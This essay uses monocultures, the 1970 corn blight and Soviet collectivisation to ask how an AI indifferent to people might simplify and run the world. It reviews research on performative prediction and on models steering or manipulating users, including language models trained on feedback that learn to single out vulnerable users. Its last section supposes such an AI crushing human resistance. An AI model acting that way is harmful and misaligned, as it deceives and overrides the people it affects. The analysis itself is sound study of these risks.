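According to Lang and Pye, four out of five of the trees that a series of storms uprooted in Germany in 1990 stood in monocultures. Spruce and pine made up about two-thirds of the country's tree cover. If monocultures had a similar share, a tree in one was about twice as likely to fall as a tree elsewhere, which is a smaller difference than the raw figure suggests.

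Mixed stands can produce more wood than pure ones. On poor soil in Washington State, foresters planted Douglas-fir with red alder, which adds nitrogen to the soil. After five decades the mixture held over 90 per cent more wood than pure Douglas-fir. On better soils the gain was smaller. In 2018, Hervé Jactel and colleagues combined 126 comparisons from around the world and found that mixtures yielded about 15 per cent more than the average of the same species grown alone.

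But a planner who wants only wood would compare the mixture with the best single species. Suppose spruce alone yields 120 units and beech alone yields 80. Their average is 100, so a mixture that yields 15 per cent more than the average produces 115, slightly less than pure spruce. This helps explain why owners kept planting spruce even though some German foresters had argued for mixed forests since the nineteenth century.

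American public forestry gave up the uniform ideal for a different reason. In *Cabbages and Kings*, McQuillan (1993) describes how the US Forest Service, following a Prussian model, spent years planning to replace old forests with vigorous young stands. The agency dropped the plans in the late 1980s, when the public realised that a steady yield of timber meant the end of ancient forests. The young stands would have grown wood quickly, but by then people wanted more from forests than timber.

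### Higher yields from uniform crops

Farming offers stronger evidence for simplification. American farmers harvested about 24 bushels of maize an acre in the 1930s, before most of them had switched to hybrids, and about 177 in 2023. Hybrid plants in a field are nearly identical, so they ripen together at about the same height, and one machine can harvest them all. Fertiliser, weedkillers and better machinery account for much of the increase, but they also work best on a uniform crop.

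The Green Revolution spread a similar approach to poorer countries from the 1960s. Traditional wheat and rice grew tall, and heavy fertiliser made them top-heavy, so they fell over before harvest. Plant breeders, including the American Norman Borlaug, produced varieties with short, stiff stems that could carry more grain. Between 1960 and 2000, average yields in developing countries roughly tripled for wheat and doubled for rice. Critics point to polluted water, falling water tables and farmers who could not afford the fertiliser. The falling water tables threaten future harvests, but the programme succeeded by the planners' main standard, which was more grain.

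Growing one crop for a long time does not necessarily ruin the land either. At Rothamsted, an English research station, scientists have grown wheat in the same field since 1843. Evans reports that yields on the unfertilised plot have stayed low but stable. High yields depend on inputs from outside the farm, such as fertiliser.

Simplified farms bring in new genes, among other things. In 1973 the International Rice Research Institute, in the Philippines, released a rice called IR26 that resisted the brown planthopper, an insect that sucks sap from the stems. Within about three years, planthoppers in several countries had adapted to it, and breeders had to replace it. When a virus called grassy stunt attacked the new rices, the institute tested more than 6,000 samples from its collection and found strong resistance in just one, a wild rice from India.

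Scott argues that modern hybrids survive only because of the more varied crops that preceded them. The wild rice case supports his argument, but it also shows that planners need to keep little of the old variety in the fields, since breeders needed only seeds in cold storage and the skill to use them.

### The corn blight of 1970

To make hybrid maize seed, a company plants two lines near each other and must stop one from pollinating itself. Crews used to walk the rows and pull off that line's tassels, which carry the pollen. In the 1950s companies began to eliminate this tedious job by changing the plant. They used maize with a trait called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which keeps the tassels from producing working pollen.

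Plants inherit the trait only from the mother, through genes outside the cell nucleus, so breeders could add it to many otherwise different varieties. By 1970 about 85 per cent of American hybrid maize had it. A farmer who planted several varieties to spread the risk was probably planting the same trait in all of them.

That summer a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight spread north from the Gulf Coast. The strain makes a toxin that attacks mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Maize with the Texas trait has an unusual protein in its mitochondria that stops the pollen from developing, which saved labour, but the same protein lets the toxin damage the plant. Breeders in the Philippines had reported in 1961 that such maize suffered badly from leaf blight, but American companies went on using it.

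The country lost about 15 per cent of its crop, and some southern farmers lost nearly everything. Average yields fell from about 86 bushels an acre in 1969 to 72 in 1970. They recovered to 88 in 1971, as companies went back to seed without the trait, the weather turned less favourable to the fungus, and crews pulled tassels by hand again.

Even in 1970, American farmers harvested three times as much maize per acre as in the 1930s. One disaster on that scale does not outweigh the gains from hybrid maize. But it could easily have been worse, and recovery depended on stocks of older seed and on tens of thousands of people, many of them teenagers, who could do the job that breeders had eliminated.

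### When a mixture is worth its lower yield

A simple calculation shows when uniformity pays. Suppose a uniform stand yields 120 units in a normal period but loses 60 per cent in a pest outbreak, while a mixed stand yields 100 and loses 15 per cent. If the chance of an outbreak is *p*, their average yields are

uniform: 120 − 72p

mixed: 100 − 15p.

They are equal when 57p = 20, or p ≈ 0.35, so the uniform stand is better on average when the chance of an outbreak is below about 35 per cent.

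The relevant risk is the chance of an outbreak before the harvest. Maize is harvested every year, so a 35 per cent risk would mean a disaster in more than one year out of three, far worse than the American record. A spruce stand that takes 80 years to mature reaches the same risk with an annual chance of only about 0.54 per cent, or one outbreak in 185 years. Even if yields and losses were identical for both crops, a planner might sensibly grow uniform maize and mixed forest.

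A short cycle also makes mistakes easier to correct. Scott notes that three generations of maize take three years, while three generations of trees can take two hundred. American seed companies removed the Texas trait within a couple of seasons. A German owner whose spruce dies can plant something else next spring, but will not live to see the new trees mature.

Average losses don't show whether farms fail together. Suppose each of 100 farms has a 10 per cent chance of losing its whole crop in any year. The average loss is 10 per cent whether or not the failures are linked. If the farms fail independently, the total loss will nearly always stay below 20 per cent, but if a shared weakness makes them all fail at once, they will lose nothing in most years and everything in about one year out of ten.

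Most cases lie somewhere between. If each farm's loss has variance σ² and the correlation between any two farms is ρ, the variance of the average loss over *n* farms is

σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ].

With many farms, the first term almost disappears and the variance is about ρσ². In this example, σ is 30 percentage points. The standard deviation of the loss across 100 farms is 3 points with no correlation and about 21 points with a correlation of 0.5. In the correlated case, adding another thousand farms hardly lowers it.

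A country that loses its harvest can use its reserves or buy from abroad, so it can tolerate some risk of its crops failing together. An AI running the whole world's economy could not import. If it needed 70 per cent of normal output to keep its machines repaired and powered, it would do better to lose 10 per cent every year than to lose half once in 20 years, even though the second loss averages only 2.5 per cent a year.

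### Systems tuned to expected shocks

A planner can reduce risk by preparing for known dangers, but the preparation may create new weaknesses. The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle called this "highly optimized tolerance" in a 1999 paper. They argued that systems designed for high performance in an uncertain world become very robust to the disturbances their designers expected, but very sensitive to design flaws and unexpected disturbances.

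Their main example was a model forest on a grid. When a spark lands on a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. A designer can leave squares empty as firebreaks, which leaves room for fewer trees. The best design puts the firebreaks where sparks are most likely.

A row of 100 plots shows the effect. One spark falls each season, and experience suggests that it always lands in the first 20 plots. The designer leaves plots 5, 10, 15 and 20 empty and plants the other 96. A spark then burns at most four trees, and the average harvest is 92.8 trees. A more cautious neighbour leaves every tenth plot empty, plants 90 trees, and harvests an average of 81.9.

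If the climate changes and a spark can land anywhere, the neighbour still averages 81.9 trees a season. The tuned forest has 80 trees in an unbroken line, which burn in four seasons out of five, so its average falls to 31.4. The designer had read the available evidence correctly, and had gained the extra 11 trees a season by leaving out protection that was unnecessary according to that evidence.

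Spruce plantations fit this pattern fairly well. Foresters suited them to the nineteenth-century climate and timber market, and they performed well until a run of hot, dry years. The Texas trait also fits, because breeders had tested it against the diseases then common in American fields. The model explains why a long record of success can be poor evidence about a new kind of shock. It does not show that every efficient system will collapse, because some only ever face the dangers their builders expected.

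### An economy run by copies of one AI

An AI that replaced human managers with copies of itself would create a new kind of monoculture, because the copies would start with the same blind spots. If one copy misreads a vibration pattern in a pump, the others will probably misread it too, and every plant with that pump may fail in the same way. Human managers make more mistakes of some kinds, but because they trained in different places, they seldom all make the same mistake at once.

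Ordinary software has already failed like this. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The company withdrew the update after little more than an hour, but technicians had to restart many of them by hand.

The comparison with crops is imperfect. Maize plants with the same genes cannot warn each other about a fungus, but one copy of an AI could report a fault to the others, and the fault might be corrected in all of them the same day. Copies that had worked at different sites would also have learned different things. However, a bad correction sent to every copy could cause widespread failure, as when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers, and a copy cannot report a fault it does not recognise.

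An AI could reduce the risk by running several different models, trying each update at a few sites first, and keeping older versions in storage, as rice breeders keep old seeds. Storing a model costs far less than giving up a sixth of a forest's yield. It would be harder to find models that fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models with different names may share a weakness, as the maize varieties of 1970 did. An AI might also hesitate to run models whose goals could differ from its own.

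A shared weakness would be much more dangerous if people were resisting the AI, since a flaw they found in one captured machine would work against all the others at once. The chance of an outbreak would then depend on how hard they looked for flaws, and past years without one would be little help in estimating it.

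## Whether learning systems push the world towards what they can predict

People chose what to simplify when they planned the spruce forests, container ports and robot warehouses. A learning system might simplify its surroundings without anyone planning it, because a world that fits its model is easier to predict. This could happen if its designers made predictability its goal, if its training happened to reward changes that made prediction easier, or if a simpler world helped it reach some other goal, such as making steel.

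### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting could not work, because an authoritative forecast would change what people did and so make itself wrong. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes two replies from 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by Herbert Simon. Simon considered election forecasts that sway voters. If the result changes with the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast must equal the result it causes.

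In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought into machine learning the idea that a prediction can influence what it predicts. They call such predictions performative. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default will charge more interest, which makes default more likely. The bank then retrains its model on the loans it has made, and the new model affects the next round of loans.

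Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result from using the model with those settings. A stable point is a choice of settings θ* that gives the lowest average error on D(θ*), the data that result from its own use. Retraining on that data returns the same model.

Suppose a planning system forecasts how many spare pumps a group of plants will use each month. The plants replace pumps more readily when the stores are full, so on average they use 10 plus half the forecast. A forecast of 10 leads to an average use of 15. After retraining, the system forecasts 15, and use rises to 17.5. Each retraining halves the forecast's distance from 20, where the forecast matches average use because 10 + 20/2 = 20.

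Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for suitably smooth measures of error, retraining converges whenever

εβ/γ < 1.

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, β how strongly the slope of the error responds to the data, and γ how sharply the error curves around its minimum. With squared error, the pump example has ε = ½ and β = γ = 2, so the distance halves each round. If the plants instead used 10 plus one and a half times the forecast, the forecasts would run 10, 25, 47.5 and keep growing. Some systems have no stable point. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower, so retraining flips between 0 and 1 for ever. Something similar can happen when drivers avoid a road because an app predicts congestion there.

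A stable point need not be simple. If the plants' use of pumps also varies at random from month to month, it will vary just as much around 20 as it did before. A stable point also need not be good. The plants might manage well with 12 pumps, but the planner would never learn this from its records, which match its forecast of 20. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which methods that look for a stable point end up with the model with the highest error on the data it creates.

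A system can also reduce its error by making the world easier to predict, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose it lands heads 70 per cent of the time after a forecast of 50 per cent, and each extra percentage point of forecast adds a fifth of a point. Retraining settles on a forecast of 75 per cent, which is then correct. But a forecast of 83 per cent has a slightly lower average squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188, even though the coin then lands heads only 77 per cent of the time. The error falls because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that such cases exist for every strictly proper scoring rule, a type of formula that normally rewards honest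 forecasts.

Ordinary retraining does not find the 83 per cent forecast, because it treats the latest data as given. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a wide class of methods that learn continuously also converge to stability. So a system that learns from a world it influences will not necessarily steer that world towards what it can predict. Much depends on how its developers train and select it.

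### Training that rewards an easier world

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied which training methods lead to steering. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that a system's own behaviour causes in its input data. They call an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the system learns to behave as though the incentive did not exist.

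In the simplest test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast is always zero. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero on the next round. The program can therefore make its next task easier by making a worse forecast now. Ordinary training, which only reduces the current error, almost never taught the program to do this.

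Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often did use their forecasts to make the task easier, even though the measure of success had not changed. The selection step compared learners after their earlier forecasts had affected the task, so it could favour those that had given up some accuracy to simplify it.

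In another test, a program played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raised its immediate reward by half a point but lowered its next reward by a full point. The researchers set the program to maximise only the current reward, so it should always have defected, but population-based training often produced cooperation. Even without the selection step used in that training, a standard method called Q-learning cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five. It usually repeated its previous move, so its estimate of the value of cooperating included some of the reward that came from having cooperated before.

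The same team simulated a news site on which seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. Population-based training produced accurate click predictions sooner, but it also changed users' interests more. The user base changed faster too, and typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Selection caused extra shift only in learners that were more than 60 per cent accurate, which suggests that stronger learners may be more prone to steering. Moving learners between copies of their environment, so that none benefited from its own changes, largely prevented steering in the two simple tests but not on the news site.

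Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, represented each simulated user's tastes as a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users whose tastes moved to around 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, so a recommender could satisfy them more reliably. The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender with one that used reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) to maximise engagement over many recommendations.

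| Recommender | Engagement | Value of the same choices by users' original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The unpenalised reinforcement learner moved most users' tastes to one region of the circle. Users engaged more with what it showed them, but by their original tastes those items had slightly negative value. The penalty prevented most of this but somewhat reduced engagement.

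Both teams built the opportunity into their simulations. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which the recommender would gain by changing users' preferences, and Krueger and colleagues made users' interests shift whenever they saw an article. The experiments show that training can produce systems that exploit such an opportunity even when nobody asked for that behaviour, but they don't measure how often real systems do so. They are also old, and the news recommender was a single-layer network. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with the large models of 2025 or 2026.

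*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) is the closest later work. Williams and Carroll trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate those users. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. This is steering by a much more capable system, but the training rewarded approval rather than predictability, and a manipulated user might become more approving without becoming easier to predict.

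Studies of real people have found smaller effects. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), researchers told listeners before each song whether a recommendation system expected them to like it. These cues influenced how much people liked the songs, particularly when they trusted the system. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which predictive text led people to write shorter, more predictable picture captions. The next model would have an easier task if it were trained on those captions, although nobody designed the keyboard for this purpose.

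This sort of side effect isn't inevitable. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) examined 6,875 essays and found that AI assistance made the essays more alike in some features of their structure. But a different prompt to the same AI could make the essays more varied.

### When predictability is the goal

In *SMiRL* ("surprise minimizing reinforcement learning"), Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) built an agent to seek predictability. As the agent plays a game, it keeps a statistical model of the situations it has met. After each action, it receives a reward of log p(s), where p(s) is the probability its model gave to the new situation s, and then updates the model. Familiar situations therefore bring higher rewards than strange ones.

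In the video game *Tetris*, falling blocks pile up unless the player completes rows, which then disappear. The agent learned to play almost perfectly, although nobody had rewarded it for clearing rows or surviving, because clearing rows kept the board looking much the same. For similar reasons, the agent learned to dodge fireballs in the game *Doom*, and a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff. Agents that sought novelty instead built ever more varied piles of blocks and jumped off the cliff.

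The agent could also put up with disorder for a while to gain order later. In a maze with enemies, it learned to search for the doors to a safe room, even though finding them meant more surprises at first. It learned to do this only after the researchers added a reward for exploring.

SMiRL is good evidence that an agent rewarded for predictability will impose order on its surroundings, but weak evidence about how agents with other rewards behave. Even a SMiRL agent needs surroundings that become disordered on their own, because in stable surroundings it can earn its reward by doing almost nothing. For this reason, Berseth and colleagues expected it to do poorly at most Atari games. Engineers may still find the method useful in small amounts. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added the surprise reward, with a weight of 0.12, to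 a simulated system for setting energy prices, and energy use became steadier.

Language models can satisfy a reward for predictability even more easily. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), a small model rewarded only for being certain about each next piece of text produced the same character in response to every prompt after a few updates. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports better results from a similar reward, so such rewards don't always cause collapse. Other rewards can also make a model's output less varied. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's answers became steadily more alike as reinforcement learning raised its reward. In all these cases, the model simplified its own output without changing the world.

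A similar problem arises for the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which holds that living things act to minimise surprise. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith objects, in a passage quoted in the book review *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, that a creature that wanted only this would stay in a dark room forever. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* replies that surprise depends on what a creature expects, and that most creatures would find it very surprising to be shut in a dark room. This reply counts a creature's preferences among its expectations, so a creature can minimise surprise even in complex surroundings.

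### Wentworth's identity

The same point helps to explain a result by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*. The mathematics is correct, but "description" has a special meaning, so the title can be misread as saying that every agent with a goal is trying to make the world easier to describe in the ordinary sense.

An efficient code gives short names to likely things, as Morse code gives a single dot to the letter e. If a model assigns probability P(x) to a state x, the best code for that model uses −log₂ P(x) bits. Now take any agent whose utility for each state is u(x), and define a model by

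P(x) = 2^u(x) / Z,

where Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all states, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The code length is then log₂ Z − u(x). Since Z is the same for every state, raising the average utility by one unit shortens the average code by one bit.

Consider a gardener who is choosing between four gardens.

| Garden | Utility | Probability in the model | Code length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildflower meadow | 2 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
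| Mixed border | 1 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Lawn | 0 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Concrete | 0 | 1/8 | 3 bits |

The meadow has the shortest code because the gardener likes it best, even though a full description of its plants would be far longer than a description of the concrete. A commenter on Wentworth's post asked about someone who wants as many pigeonholes in a wall as possible. Wentworth replied that the right code for this person would give plain walls even longer names than walls full of holes. Another commenter imagined a world with 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and an agent that liked a random three-quarters of them. Satisfying that agent would shorten the description only from 100 bits to about 99.6, and the world could be as disorderly as before.

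Wentworth also splits the average code length into two parts:

average length = H(X) + D.

The average length is the sum of H(X), the uncertainty about which state will occur, and D, which measures how far the actual probabilities are from those in the model. Reducing H(X) makes the world more predictable, but an agent that minimises the sum may accept more uncertainty to reduce D. If the garden is certain to be concrete, H(X) is 0 and D is 3, so the average length is 3 bits. Suppose the gardener digs up the concrete and sows seeds that are equally likely to produce a meadow or a border. H(X) rises to 1 but D falls to 0.5, so the gardener prefers this less predictable garden, with its average length of 1.5 bits.

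With complete control, the gardener would certainly choose a meadow. Powerful agents may therefore make the outcomes they care about more predictable, but those outcomes can be as intricate as a meadow. The identity applies equally to an agent that wants a forest of identical spruces and to one that wants every tree to be different.

### Simpler surroundings as a means to something else

An AI making steel would have the same reasons to simplify its surroundings as a human steelmaker. Uniform ore and identical pumps would reduce what it had to measure, store and repair. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes this behaviour in people and animals, who put effort into arranging their surroundings so that life will be more predictable later.

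The best-supported explanation for why an AI might simplify the world is that doing so would help it achieve other goals. Shipping companies and seed breeders did not value uniformity for its own sake, but they imposed it wherever it was profitable. An AI able to plan would probably notice the same savings, even if its training had never rewarded predictability. The evidence that training could make an AI steer the world towards predictability as a side effect comes mainly from simulations built to allow it, and developers have little reason to make predictability a powerful AI's main goal. An AI that simplified only to achieve other goals would also do so selectively. If it made steel, it would standardise its pumps but might ignore a nearby swamp unless it flooded the works.

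Learning systems may not be able to simplify their surroundings. *Control of Cellular Automata by Moving Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested simple agents that moved around a grid and tried to change how many of its cells were full. They learned to approach their target when the cells stayed as the agents had left them, but only partly or not at all when the cells also changed by rules of their own. The agents were primitive, and a capable AI would do much better. But real environments differ in the same way, since a forest full of beetles changes on its own far more than a conveyor belt does.

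An AI would also have reasons to keep some variety. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) describes a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, because data that a model has shaped reveal less about how things would otherwise be. If every plant uses the same pump at the same speed, nobody can tell from the records whether another speed would be better. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds this trade-off into a successor to SMiRL. The new system switches between seeking and avoiding surprise, depending on which has more effect in its surroundings.

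Experimenting can gain more than it loses by disrupting a predictable system. Suppose an AI runs 101 identical plants, each making 100 units a year, and uses one of them for experiments for a year, losing its output. If there is a 5 per cent chance of finding a change that raises output at the other 100 plants by 3 per cent, a success would add 300 units a year. Over ten years the experiment is worth 0.05 × 3,000 = 150 units on average, more than the 100 units of lost output. If the AI expected to scrap the design after three years, the experiment would be worth only 45 units, and it would do better to keep all the plants the same. But if the number of plants were doubling every year, the discovery would apply to 100, then 200, then 400 of them, and the experiment would be worth 105 units even over three years.

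## Which costs of simplification matter to an agent indifferent to people

If an AI indifferent to people set aside one steel plant for experiments, it would do so to get more steel. It would have no comparable reason to spare a village on the site it wanted for its next plant. Many of the harms described in *Seeing Like a State* fell on people in the villagers' position, and the AI would disregard such harms unless it lost something too.

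### Who bears the loss

The French tax on doors and windows did lasting harm almost only to the people living in the houses. In James Scott's account, quoted in a 2017 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, an eighteenth-century tax assessor could count a house's openings without going inside. Peasants began building homes with as few openings as possible, and their health suffered for more than a century. The treasury lost some revenue, but it could recover it by raising the tax on each opening.

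A fall in timber yield, by contrast, is a loss to the forester who planted the trees, whether or not he cares about his neighbours. Planners can also lose the help of people they rely on. East German factories would have suffered if the police had arrested the fixers who bartered for their spare parts.

An agent indifferent to people would still count lost output and lost support as costs. It could ignore only harm confined to the inhabitants, and harm often spreads. When a horse dies for lack of fodder, its owner loses an animal, and anyone expecting grain from the field it ploughed may get less.

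### Soviet collectivisation

The collectivisation of Soviet farming killed millions of people, yet it gave the state much of what it wanted. Before 1917, landlords and large peasant farms had produced nearly three-quarters of the grain that reached the market. Peasants then divided up the estates, and the new smallholders ate more of their own crop. Officials could not tell how much grain there was to take, because villages had long hidden land from the tax collector. Scott reports that the census of 1917 missed about 15 per cent of the arable land.

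From 1928 the government demanded grain at a fifth of the market price and arrested people who refused to deliver it. In late 1929 Stalin began forcing peasants to pool their land, animals and tools in collective farms. As the economist Natalya Naumenko explains in *Stalin's Famine*, this made grain easier to seize, because officials could search one granary instead of a hundred homes. It also destroyed the incentive to grow more than a family needed, since the state could take all the rest.

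State collections rose from just over 10 million tons a year in the late 1920s to nearly 23 million in 1931–32, according to Harrison (1996), in *Soviet Agriculture and Industrialisation*. The harvest was shrinking, so what the peasants had left fell from more than 50 million tons to 33 million. The state's share of the crop therefore rose from about a sixth to about two-fifths. (Scott's figure for 1931, 63 per cent, looks too high.)

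The collectors also took the grain that peasants fed to their animals, so peasants had to slaughter livestock on a huge scale. Without enough horses, they could not finish the field work on time, which reduced the next harvest. In Harrison's figures, the herds took much longer to recover than the grain did.

| | 1928 | 1930 | 1932 | 1934 | 1937 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain harvest (million tons) | 63 | about 65 | about 56 | 68 | 97 |
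| Horses (millions, 1 January) | 32.1 | 31.0 | 21.7 | 15.4 | 15.9 |
| Cattle (millions, 1 January) | 60.1 | 50.6 | 38.3 | 33.5 | 47.5 |
| Sheep (millions, 1 January) | 107.0 | 93.3 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 53.8 |

Estimates of deaths in the Soviet famine of 1932–33 range from 5 million to 10.8 million, according to Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich (2024), in *New Russian Economic History*. The authorities also deported about 2.5 million people as kulaks, or prosperous peasants, most of them in the 1930s.

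Historians still disagree about how much of the harvest failure was natural. Naumenko (2021), in *The Political Economy of Famine*, attributes up to 52 per cent of Ukraine's excess deaths to collectivisation and up to 8.1 per cent to the weather. Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024), in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, found that Ukraine grew enough grain in 1932 to avoid a famine, but the government took more than 40 per cent of it. Among provinces with similar harvests, the government took more from those where more ethnic Ukrainians lived.

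The Soviet state is an imperfect model of an indifferent agent, because such an agent would have no reason to single out an ethnic group, though it would also have no reason to leave grain for people it didn't need. Naumenko cautions that the statistics can't show whether the ethnic bias came from Stalin or from local officials.

### What the state gained

Scott calls collectivisation "a qualified success" for the state, since it could now decide what farms planted, take much of the crop and prevent organised opposition. The taverns, markets, churches and mills where villagers used to meet had gone. Harrison writes that the state had learned to push 120 million peasants around, which earlier Bolsheviks had thought would bring down the regime. This required a larger secret police and a growing system of labour camps.

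Alexander thinks Scott's cases usually turned out this way. He describes them as failures when judged by the planners' humanitarian goals but "resounding successes by the command-and-control goals of the state". One of his examples is the Dutch population register, which accurately recorded how many Jews lived in the Netherlands and where. Its accuracy was one reason so few of them survived the German occupation, and some officials saved people by burning the records.

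For collectivisation, Alexander's description fits political control better than the economy. Stalin wanted a "tribute" from farming to pay for industry, but Harrison argues that it did not increase. Peasants with food to spare sold it at very high prices on unregulated markets. The state had to supply machinery to replace horses that had died, and it sent some of the grain back as famine relief. The state therefore gained less than the doubling of grain collections suggests.

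In 1928 farms employed 87 per cent of Soviet workers but produced only 48 per cent of GDP. Zhuravskaya and colleagues calculate that moving a tenth of the whole workforce into industry would have raised GDP by 34 per cent if productivity in both sectors had stayed the same. But productivity fell below its pre-revolutionary trend in both farming and manufacturing. In the models they review, Stalin's economy grew no faster than one that continued the tsarist trend. Continuing the market-based policies of the 1920s would probably have worked better, although how much better depends heavily on the assumed rate of productivity growth.

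Stalin's economy invested a much larger share of its output, which left people less to consume. *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2013) estimates that his policies cost the population the equivalent of 24 per cent of consumption between 1928 and 1940, not counting repression. A planner that wanted only factories would ignore this loss and welcome the extra investment. But it would still have reason to regret the lost productivity, because it could have built more with better farms and factories.

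Some of the farms failed even though the planners had everything they asked for. In December 1928 three American experts spent two weeks in a Chicago hotel room planning a 375,000-acre mechanised wheat farm near Rostov-on-Don, down to its work schedule. The farm grew a lot of wheat in its early years, but Scott calls it an abject economic failure. The planners had not accounted for the local soil, weather, roads and workers.

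Collective farms were generally better at producing grain than fruit, vegetables or eggs. Scott contrasts wheat, which needs little care before harvest and stores well, with raspberries, which need yearly pruning and several pickings and can spoil within hours. The state could export wheat and feed factory workers with it, so poor raspberry harvests did the state little harm.

The state needed the peasants' labour, and the peasants needed to eat, so after the famine it gave back some of the independence it had taken from them. It made its grain quotas more predictable and let families keep gardens and animals and sell what was left after taxes and quotas. By 1940 private plots occupied 13 per cent of the sown land and supplied 27 per cent of the farm produce that reached the market.

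### Injuries in robot warehouses

Amazon's warehouses allow a similar comparison in a business that cannot starve anyone. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) describes a study in which Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared injuries at the company's robotic and traditional sites. They separated severe injuries, such as broken bones, that keep people off work from injuries such as sprains and strains, after which someone may do lighter duties without taking time off.

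Robotic sites had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries but 77 per cent more of the less severe ones, and the increase was sharpest in busy periods such as Prime Day. The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Robots had taken over the walking and heavy lifting, and people who worked with them described the job as less exhausting. But they spent more of their time repeating the same few movements, and some had to pick goods two or three times as fast as workers at traditional sites.

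Earlier investigations, however, found more injuries at warehouses with robots. The news organisation Reveal examined records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses and found injury rates 50 per cent higher at those with robots, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020). Carrier Management (2020) reported that workers had to scan up to 400 items an hour in robotic warehouses, compared with about 100 in traditional ones. A union-backed group counted 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, over 54 per cent more than at other sites, according to OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers*.

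Amazon reports the opposite, saying that in 2022 its robotic sites had 15 per cent fewer recordable injuries than its other sites, and 18 per cent fewer that led to time off, according to Retail Brew's *Amazon says new robots will improve safety. Critics aren’t so sure* (2023). The disagreement is probably partly about definitions, since Amazon disputed what Reveal counted as serious. The figures also come from different years, and robotic sites may differ from the others in size, age and the goods they handle. The academic study is the most useful because it separates the two kinds of injury, which shows how robots could reduce one while increasing the other.

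The company very likely gained from the change. Burtch and colleagues did not measure productivity, but Kiva's robots had more than doubled the picking rate at Staples. With an increase like that, a company can have fewer injuries per item shipped even though each worker is more likely to be injured. Suppose 100 workers at a traditional site suffer five severe and five minor injuries a year. By the study's percentages, 100 workers at a robotic site would suffer three severe and about nine minor injuries, or about 12 in all. But if they worked twice as fast, 50 of them could do the same work, and they would suffer about six injuries, compared with 10 at the traditional site.

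Greenwood points out that injured workers cost their employer money. An absent worker costs more than one on light duties, so the injuries that became less common were probably the more expensive ones for Amazon. This doesn't show that Amazon intended to trade fewer of these injuries for more of the others, but a company that considered only its own costs might have accepted that trade.

### How harm to people can return to the planner

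People who are suffering often resist, so harm that a planner ignores may reduce output. During the Russian Civil War, Bolshevik grain seizures provoked more than 150 uprisings and left the cities short of food. In 1921 the government gave way and allowed private trade again. Collectivisation was partly meant to keep it from having to give way a second time.

An AI strong enough to crush resistance could make the same choice. Scott argues that crushing resistance made Soviet farming worse, because it left the state with unfree workers who did as little as they could. This problem would disappear if machines did the work, but an AI might have to depend on human labour for a long time first.

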